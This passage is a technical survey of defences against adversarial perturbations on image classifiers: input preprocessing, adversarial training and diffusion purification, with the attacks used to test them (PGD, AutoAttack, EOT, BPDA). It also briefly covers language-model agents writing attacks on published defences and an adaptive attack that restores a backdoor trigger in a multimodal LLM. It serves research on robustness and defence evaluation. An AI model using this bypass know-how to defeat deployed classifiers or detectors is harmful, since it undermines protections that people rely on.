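# Input preprocessing, adversarial training and diffusion purification as defences against adversarial perturbations: what each costs and where each fails

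## The attack, the three places to defend, and how costs are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the best-known demonstration, in which adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda changes the classifier's answer to "gibbon", although a person still sees a panda.

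Researchers reported in 2013 that adversarial perturbations can fool deep neural networks, and they have proposed many defences since. Input preprocessing applies a fixed transformation, such as JPEG compression, to each picture before the model receives it. Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on perturbed pictures. Diffusion purification uses a generative model to rebuild each picture before the model receives it. Each defence has a cost even when nobody is attacking, and comparing them fairly requires some care in defining the attack and what counts as a cost.

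Adversarial perturbations matter most obviously for security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a malicious file that gets past a malware detector and an advertisement that an ad-blocker takes for ordinary content. The paper also gives a reason to care when there is no attacker, which is that random tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting that failure, but a deliberate search may find it quickly.

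### How large a change is allowed

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the model and $\delta$ for the change. A loss function $L$ gives a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

that is, the most damaging change among all those of size at most $\epsilon$ (which must also leave a valid picture). The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, a way of measuring size, and the choice of norm matters as much as the choice of budget.

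The two most common norms are l-infinity and l2. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on l-infinity restricts each pixel separately, however many pixels change, while a limit on l2 restricts the total change.

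A digital picture stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value at once by up to eight of the original steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 128, for example, can become anything from 120 to 136. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by eight steps gives an l2 distance of about 1.7. A common l2 budget for such images is 0.5, which lets the attacker move every value by a little over two steps or move one value by half its range. The second option breaks the 8/255 limit, so neither budget contains the other, but 0.5 in l2 is generally the weaker threat.

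These limits are conventions. They assume that a change this small never alters what the picture shows, which is mostly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which people classified images perturbed within 8/255 to fool the team's strongest model. They estimate that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the images, so a perfect score at this limit may be the wrong goal.

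The norms also exclude many changes that a person would hardly notice. For example, tilting a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values by large amounts. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defend it because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A model that withstands small bounded changes may still fail against realistic ones.

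### Finding the perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A neural network is differentiable, so one can compute how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value. That collection of responses is the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights while the pictures stay fixed; PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. In the l-infinity form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

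$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t),\, y)\big)$$

The sign keeps only the direction, up or down, for each value, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far to move. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then moves any value that is out of bounds back to the budget's edge. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget and repeats the step many times.

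PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD, and based their training objective, which minimises this worst-case loss, on that conjecture.

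It has held up less well as a claim about testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways plain PGD can fail and make a weak model look strong. One is a badly chosen step size. The other involves the usual loss. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but makes this loss so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow.

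Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss;
- the same search with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot flatten;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that is enough to alter the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and works only by submitting pictures and reading the scores.

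AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a defence's inventors cannot undertune it, accidentally or deliberately, when testing their own work. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences and said it was not the ultimate attack. It is still the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms.

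### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of what a defence is supposed to withstand. It covers the attacker's budget, goal (any wrong answer or a particular one) and knowledge.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, except for random numbers that the defence has yet to draw. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system. When a defence sits in front of a model, the relevant grey-box attacker has the model but does not know the defence is there.

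Grey-box results tend to overstate how well such defences work, because the attacker has optimised the perturbation for a different system. An adaptive attack removes that advantage because the attacker knows the defence and optimises through the defence and the model together. Carlini and colleagues argue that we can learn much about a defence only from adaptive attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works and lacks only the key. A defender can use fresh randomness as a key, because it is replaced on every query, but not the fact that they run JPEG compression.

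Many real attackers know less than this, and a grey-box figure can be a fair estimate of how a defence fares against someone who has not heard of it. But it is a poor basis for relying on the defence once people know about it.

A defence can also survive an adaptive attack because the attack was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they tested. The defences came from leading conferences, and the inventors of almost all of them had already run adaptive evaluations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued that the inventors had mostly reused attacks built for earlier defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

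That conclusion is weaker now that language-model agents can write some of these attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 published defence implementations and had them write the attack. The best agent succeeded on 21%. In the conference version of the same work, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 37% for an ensemble of agents. Attackers now have much better models than those tested, so a defence that relies on nobody taking the trouble to study it is less safe than it was.

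### When the gradient misleads

PGD and most related attacks follow gradients, so they fail when the gradient is missing or useless, even if perturbations within the budget would still fool the model. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which a defence's design can produce it. A step such as rounding has no useful derivative, a random step makes the gradient different on every run, and a long chain of computations can shrink the gradient to nothing or make it extremely large.

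Preprocessing often has the first problem, and diffusion purification has the second and third, so two standard corrections come up frequently in work on both defences.

For randomness the correction is expectation over transformation, or EOT. One run's gradient is mostly noise, so the attacker averages over several:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_n}{n}, \qquad v_i = \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),\, y)$$

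Here $v_i$ is the gradient from run $i$, which uses a fresh draw $r_i$ of the defence's random numbers. The average points towards changes that work across most draws. Averaging also multiplies the attacker's computation by $n$, which is an obstacle when a single run already requires a lot of computation.

For steps without a usable derivative there is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, to see what it does to the picture, and substitutes a smooth stand-in only when working out the gradient backwards. For a preprocessor $g$ the stand-in can be almost embarrassingly simple. A preprocessor is meant to leave ordinary pictures nearly as they were, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

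$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This is awkward for the whole idea of preprocessing. The more faithfully a transformation preserves clean pictures, the better the stand-in tends to fit.

With these tools, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a single conference, all described as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the other two was the adversarial training of Mądry's group, which kept 47% accuracy on small colour images at an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

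Gradient masking leaves signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attack with an unlimited budget failing on some pictures, which should be impossible. Researchers began using a list of five such signs as a test, which a defence passed if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases and cannot settle whether a defence masks gradients. The methods for getting around masking have limits too. BPDA approximates the gradient using a stand-in for part of the defence, and a poor stand-in makes the attack weak.

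### Where each defence acts and when it charges

A picture on its way to an answer first passes through whatever stands in front of the model, then through the model. Preprocessing and purification both occupy the first position. A preprocessor applies the same cheap rule to every picture; a purifier adds noise and has a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, reconstruct something close to the original. Adversarial training adds nothing to the route and changes the weights of the model at the end of it. (Detectors, which refuse suspicious inputs, are another line of defence. They aim at rejecting an attacked picture, where these three aim at answering it correctly.)

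The three defences need compute at different times. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute up front because it involves attacking the model repeatedly as it learns, often with a great deal of extra data. After that, a query takes no more compute than it would on any model of the same size. Preprocessing needs no training and adds a little computation to every query. Purification needs a diffusion model already trained on suitable images, and runs that model, usually several times, on every query. However, preprocessing and purification can protect a model that the defender did not train and cannot retrain.

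All three can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and this charge recurs on every query whether or not an attacker ever turns up.

### The measures

Most of the numbers come from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. Its perturbation budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet.

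Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system answers correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under a stated attack. As of April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 lists an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, an adversarially trained network, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

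Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers report accuracy under the attacks they tried. The result is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can only lower. MeanSparse, second on the leaderboard, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an evaluation with BPDA lowered its score to 73.10%. A stronger attack also lowered the score of k-Winners-Take-All, a much older entry, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

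The leaderboard covers the three families unevenly. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standardised attack tests them reliably. The first two rules exclude many preprocessors and the usual diffusion purifiers. Figures for those defences come from separate papers, each using its own attacks, so they deserve more suspicion than leaderboard entries.

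Clean cost is the clean accuracy lost to the defence, in percentage points:

$$\text{clean cost} = \text{clean accuracy without the defence} - \text{clean accuracy with it}$$

The effect of a preprocessor or purifier on clean accuracy is easy to measure by removing the defence and running the same model again. Adversarial training produces a different model, so someone has to choose an undefended one to compare it with, and the choice matters a good deal. The top leaderboard entry loses 1.1 points against the leaderboard's undefended network, but 5.8 against the best undefended CIFAR-10 result on record, 99.50%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made such comparisons for 186 adversarially trained models and found that papers almost never report the undefended figure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average loss was 12.0 points against the best undefended model and 7.6 against one with the same or a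 similar architecture. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training itself, though the two models may still differ in training data.

Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated threat model. It equals clean accuracy when the attacker's budget is zero, and falls to zero for every classifier when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture. Anyone who picks the budget afterwards can get any figure in between. Even the standard budgets give very different results for the same system. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested DiffPure, an influential diffusion purifier, on CIFAR-10 using PGD with EOT. Its robust accuracy was 79.45% at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 46.84% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

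## Input preprocessing: what fixed transformations remove and what passes through them

The simplest preprocessors take less than a millisecond per image. They are based on the assumption that a perturbation is more fragile than the image's content, so a crude transformation can destroy the perturbation and leave the object recognisable. This assumption usually holds for perturbations made without knowledge of the transformation, but usually not for those designed to get past it.

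### Rounding away small changes

Bit-depth reduction allows each colour value fewer levels. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $b$ bits,

$$g_b(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

A picture usually has 8 bits, or 256 levels, per colour. Reducing it to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 of the original steps apart. Every value from 102 to 118 becomes 109, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot change the result for a pixel value of 110. But 127 becomes 109 while 128 becomes 146, so a change of one step there grows to about 36.

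JPEG, the common photo format, also rounds, but it rounds patterns instead of single values. Compression has four main steps:

1. Separate brightness from colour.
2. Store the colour at lower resolution, since people are less sensitive to colour detail.
3. Cut the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard.
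4. Quantise: divide each coefficient by a step size $q$ and round to the nearest whole number. Decompression multiplies by $q$ again.

A coefficient $c$ with step size $q$ therefore comes back as $q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$. Steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people barely notice, and a quality setting from 1 to 100 scales the step sizes.

Suppose the step size is 10 and a coefficient is 37, which rounds to 40. If a perturbation adds 2, the coefficient becomes 39, which also rounds to 40, so rounding removes the shift. If the perturbation adds 9, the coefficient becomes 46, which rounds to 50, so the shift grows from 9 to 10.

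Rounding is much less effective against an attacker who chooses changes with the rounding in mind. A coefficient of 44 normally rounds to 40, but adding just 2 makes it round to 50. An attacker who can move every brightness value in a block by 8 steps out of 255 can shift any one coefficient by more than 50.

### Moving and rebuilding the picture

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression at quality 75 alongside three more complex transformations.

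Cropping and rescaling an image shifts and stretches any adversarial perturbation in it, and a perturbation computed for one exact alignment of pixels then tends to lose its effect. One such defence cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's predictions.

Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and fills the picture in again as smoothly as it can. It looks for the picture $z$ that solves

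$$\min_{z}\; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $M$ is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest. The first term holds $z$ close to the kept pixels. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for a speckled picture and small for a smooth one, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters.

Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million 5-by-5 patches taken from clean photographs. For each place in the picture, it chooses one of the closest matches, and it hides the seams between patches. None of the attacker's pixels reach the model, but they still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

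Another option is to add random noise to try to mask the perturbation. The model then has to work on noisy images, which usually means retraining it on them.

Later defences relied more on randomness. Xie and colleagues enlarged each picture to a random size and padded it with a random margin of zeros. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) uses many more random transformations. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it draws them from ten groups, such as swirling, zooming, colour changes and JPEG, and applies them in random order with random settings.

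### Good results against attackers who did not know

Guo's team attacked a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier with 76% clean accuracy. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, a single gradient step), its iterated version, and DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for a very small perturbation. The attacker had access to the model but did not know about the transformation. The model classified 40–60% of attacked images correctly with averaging over crops, and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting.

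Part of the remaining loss arose because the classifier had not been trained on transformed images. When Guo and colleagues trained networks on such images, quilting withstood 80–90% of attacks designed against the original network. When the attacker had the retrained network but not the transformation, accuracy was at most 50%, and JPEG and bit-depth reduction did worse than the other defences. Clean accuracy for the three elaborate defences was between 65% and 70%, a loss of 6 to 11 points.

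Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, built a defence on JPEG compression. They retrained the classifier on compressed pictures so that it would tolerate heavier compression, a step they called vaccination. SHIELD combines four such models, trained at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, by majority vote. It also compresses each 8-by-8 block of a picture at a quality drawn at random from those four, so an attacker cannot predict the rounding exactly.

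| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 9.78% | 7.49% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83% | 74.36% | 55.18% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32% | 71.91% | 61.47% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.34% | 62.43% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.88% | 65.63% |

DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so its pictures sit just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push them back. The near-complete recovery in the DeepFool column is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Iterated FGSM is a better test because it pushes pictures further across the boundary. Against it, heavier compression recovers more pictures but loses more accuracy on clean ones, and SHIELD gets the best result while lowering clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Das and colleagues discussed two attacks that optimise through JPEG but tested SHIELD against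 neither.

### Attacks that include the transformation

Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five of Guo's transformations using the two corrections from the previous section. They averaged gradients (EOT) to bypass cropping, and treated the transformation as the identity function when computing gradients (BPDA) to bypass bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They needed both corrections to bypass total variation minimisation and quilting.

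They used the smallest budget in Guo's paper, a perturbation with 1% of the picture's own l2 size. Guo's strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy there. The new attack reduced it to 0%, and every attacked picture received the particular wrong label the attacker had chosen. (Quilting may do better if the attacker does not know exactly how it works, as a footnote concedes.)

Randomly enlarging and padding the input was no more effective. The defence's inventors measured 32.8% accuracy under their best attack. They dismissed as "computationally impossible" a stronger attack that would average over many more random choices. With EOT, Athalye's team reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

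### Why a fixed, public transformation is a weak defence

If a preprocessor $g$ is fixed and public, the combined system $f(g(x))$ is just another classifier with an unusual first layer. The attacker can run a copy, search for an input change that alters its answer, and confirm that the change works before using it. The defence holds only if no permitted change produces a wrong answer. There is little reason to expect this of an ordinary preprocessor, because it has to preserve the details that distinguish one class from another, and ordinarily trained models respond strongly to tiny changes in those details. A harsher transformation lets through fewer of the attacker's changes but also reduces accuracy on clean inputs more.

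Being fixed and public does not prove that a preprocessor will fail, since an adversarially trained network is also fixed and public and resists some attacks. A preprocessor could in principle turn every permitted perturbation of an image into an input the model classifies correctly. The argument against real preprocessors therefore depends on two further facts, that attackers can get a usable gradient through or around them and that enough harmful changes survive them. Random transformations are meant to spoil the gradient, and some recent compressors may let fewer harmful changes through.

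### Random transformations

Randomised preprocessing has mostly been a weak defence. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran published attacks on five randomised defences without averaging gradients over random draws. Plain PGD still succeeded on 99.0% of images against Guo's defence and 100% against random enlarging and padding. Against Guo's defence, it needed 1,000 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. An attack that takes many small steps gets a new random draw at each step, so it averages over the randomness anyway.

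BaRT is far more random, and its inventors reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin et al., 2022) attributed much of that advantage to a poor gradient approximation in the attack used to test BaRT, and built a stronger attack with exact gradients. BaRT still kept some robustness, as *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a custom white-box attack.

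Adding still more randomness makes the model less accurate, so the defender retrains it to give the same answer whichever random transformation is drawn. But once the draw no longer affects the answer, it no longer hinders the attacker either.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Each input is one number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variance 1, and the model answers by the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. Retraining moves the model's threshold to match, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. For a budget of 0.5 and added noise of variance 1, their formulas give these figures:

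| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, model retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao's team measured robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. The noise raises this share slightly, but the gain disappears with retraining and voting. The noise never improves robust accuracy, and it raises the share only because it has already made many answers wrong before the attack begins.

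Real networks showed a similar pattern. On ten ImageNet classes with up to six BaRT transformations, retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90% and the attack's success rate close to 100%. Strong noise left some protection. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, half the full brightness range, an attack aiming for a chosen wrong class succeeded on 40.3% of ImageNet pictures after 1,000 gradient computations. The attack had a hard goal and limited computation, so this result makes the defence look stronger than it is. Averaging over noise can also certify that no change below a certain size alters the answer.

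### Compressors that produce realistic pictures

The best evidence against the general argument comes from learned image compression, in which neural networks do the encoding and decoding. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these compressors in front of ImageNet classifiers, each under several attacks. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 with ten PGD steps. The last column uses BPDA with a neural network trained to imitate the compressor, instead of the identity function.

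| Compressor | No attack | Attacker unaware | Gradient through the compressor | Do-nothing stand-in | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

With JPEG compression, accuracy falls from 60.76% against an attacker unaware of the defence to nearly zero against the best adaptive attacker. Hyperprior, a learned compressor that tries to reproduce the original pixels, is a clear example of gradient masking. It appears unaffected when the attacker uses Hyperprior's own gradients, which are no better than random noise, but fails completely when the attacker uses gradients from a model trained to stand in for it.

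CRDR has a realism setting, which controls how closely its output resembles natural photographs in general. At high realism, it fills in plausible texture where compression has removed detail, and Räber and colleagues think this texture replaces part of the perturbation. Attacks that use the true gradient work about as well against CRDR as any others, which suggests that gradient masking is not the main reason for its robustness.

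Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 came from stopping the attack after only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell from 24.36% after ten steps to 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, its accuracy after 400 steps was 19.22%, compared with 7.68% for the low-realism setting and 0.26% for JPEG. A fixed, public preprocessor can therefore retain a little robustness against an adaptive attacker, but at a clean accuracy of only 62%. CRDR also combines poorly with adversarial training, lowering the accuracy of every robust model that Räber's team put behind it.

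### Newer tests on other systems

Two papers from 2026 repeat the comparison between unaware and adaptive attackers outside image classification. In *Control Your View*, JPEG at quality 90 completely stopped an attack on learned compression until the attacker included a differentiable version of JPEG in the search. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* plants a hidden trigger in a model that reads pictures and text. Reducing the trigger picture to 4 bits cut the attack's success from 98.9% to zero, but an adaptive attacker restored it to about 99% at every bit depth and to between 82.5% and 93.0% against JPEG.

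JPEG compression was a more effective defence in *DRIFT* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with a printed-style patch in the camera's view. Compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and an adaptive attack raised it only to 28.7%. That is well below the rate without JPEG, but one adaptive attack does not rule out a more successful one.

In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a filter modelled on the retina with two baselines, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Under PGD, accuracy fell to about 10% with both baselines but stayed between 44% and 68% with the retinal filter. This advantage disappeared when training let gradients pass through the filter, which makes gradient masking a likely explanation.

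Compression can make a model easier to fool if the attacker perturbs the picture after it is compressed. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compressed clean pictures and then perturbed them. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, FGSM left 23.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones, at similar visible distortion. The researchers found that compression shrinks the margin by which the correct class beats its nearest rival, so a smaller perturbation can change the prediction. A defender therefore needs to know that nobody can alter the picture between the compressor and the model.

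### When preprocessing is still reasonable

Preprocessing takes little compute, and against attackers who do not know about it, it often recovers a large share of the lost accuracy, though how much depends on the attack. Mild settings (JPEG at quality 90 and 6-bit colour) had little effect on the attacks in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026). These attacks optimise a perturbation over many altered copies of an image so that it transfers to unfamiliar models, and such a perturbation can also survive a filter the attacker did not know about. Stronger settings damage the signal the model needs. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), JPEG at quality 90 slightly helped detectors of AI-generated images under attack, but heavier compression cancelled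 the gain.

How much a filter recovers also depends on the model. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, ran six filters on 500 pictures attacked with single-step FGSM. The best filter recovered 52.23% of them for ResNet-50, 25.99% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are small networks for cameras and other edge devices, and Mukta and colleagues attribute the lower recovery to the networks' depthwise-separable design, in which each layer filters its channels separately.

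The EfficientNetB0 figure looks more like a fault in the experiment. The perturbation was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about an eighth of one brightness step, so the attacked pictures were almost identical to the clean ones and should have stayed so after JPEG compression. Yet after compression at quality 50, the network classified 80.4% of clean pictures correctly and 0.6% of attacked ones. The gap between the other two networks is easier to believe and is a good reason to test a filter on the model it will protect.

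Keeping the preprocessing secret is a fragile defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) observes that attackers can often guess the preprocessing steps because so few are in common use. It proposes instead encrypting each file with a secret key before the model reads it. The defender can at least replace the key if it leaks.

Preprocessing can also raise an alarm instead of correcting the answer. Xu, Evans and Qi proposed this in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). The system runs the model on the original picture and on a rounded or smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the predicted probabilities $p$ differ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

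$$\|p(x) - p(g(x))\|_1 > \tau$$

A filter can be used to detect adversarial images by comparing the model's answers with and without it. The filter then only has to change the wrong answer, not restore the right one. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.80% on handwritten digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. But *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) evaded the detector by running existing attacks at stronger settings. An adaptive attacker can also search for an image that gets the same wrong answer with and without the filter.

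Mukta and colleagues' results count against their recommendation of this kind of detector for small networks. On EfficientNetB0, the filters lowered clean accuracy by about 24 points on average and almost never corrected an attacked prediction. The detector needs filtering to change the network's output much more on attacked pictures than on clean ones. If filtering leaves the attacked predictions unchanged, as they write, the detector would reject clean pictures and let the attacked ones through.

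## Adversarial training: how it works and how much robustness it gives

Adversarial training generates perturbations during training and teaches the classifier to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Preprocessing alone leaves the classifier unchanged, so any harmful perturbation that gets through the filter still fools it.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

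$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled pictures. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the worst-case loss for a picture is small enough, no permitted change can produce a wrong answer, so an exact solution would give a guarantee. In practice, training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximisation.

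On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, often 128, and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack the batch with PGD. Mądry's team used seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, using the original correct labels.
4. Hold the perturbed pictures fixed and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

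Training then discards the perturbations, which were computed against weights that have since been updated. In the next epoch (one pass through the training data), it computes a new perturbation for each image.

Step 4 holds the perturbation fixed while updating the weights, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a small step against the gradient at the worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in Mądry's experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

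A very simple model shows what the objective rewards. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the model answers by the sign of a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$. The worst permitted change then has an exact formula:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear model gives each value a weight of 0.01, no single value matters much, but an attacker who can change every value by up to 8/255 can shift the model's output by about 0.96. The maximum shift is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training penalises that sum, which discourages the model from relying on many faint cues.

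Deep networks also need more capacity for adversarial training than for ordinary training. The boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole box of permitted changes around each picture, so it has to be more complicated than one that only separates the pictures themselves. When Mądry's team trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer to every picture, although they could learn the task from clean pictures. The team's main CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than the standard design it was based on.

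### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wanted explicit control over how much clean accuracy the defender gives up. They split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get the model to answer wrongly, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

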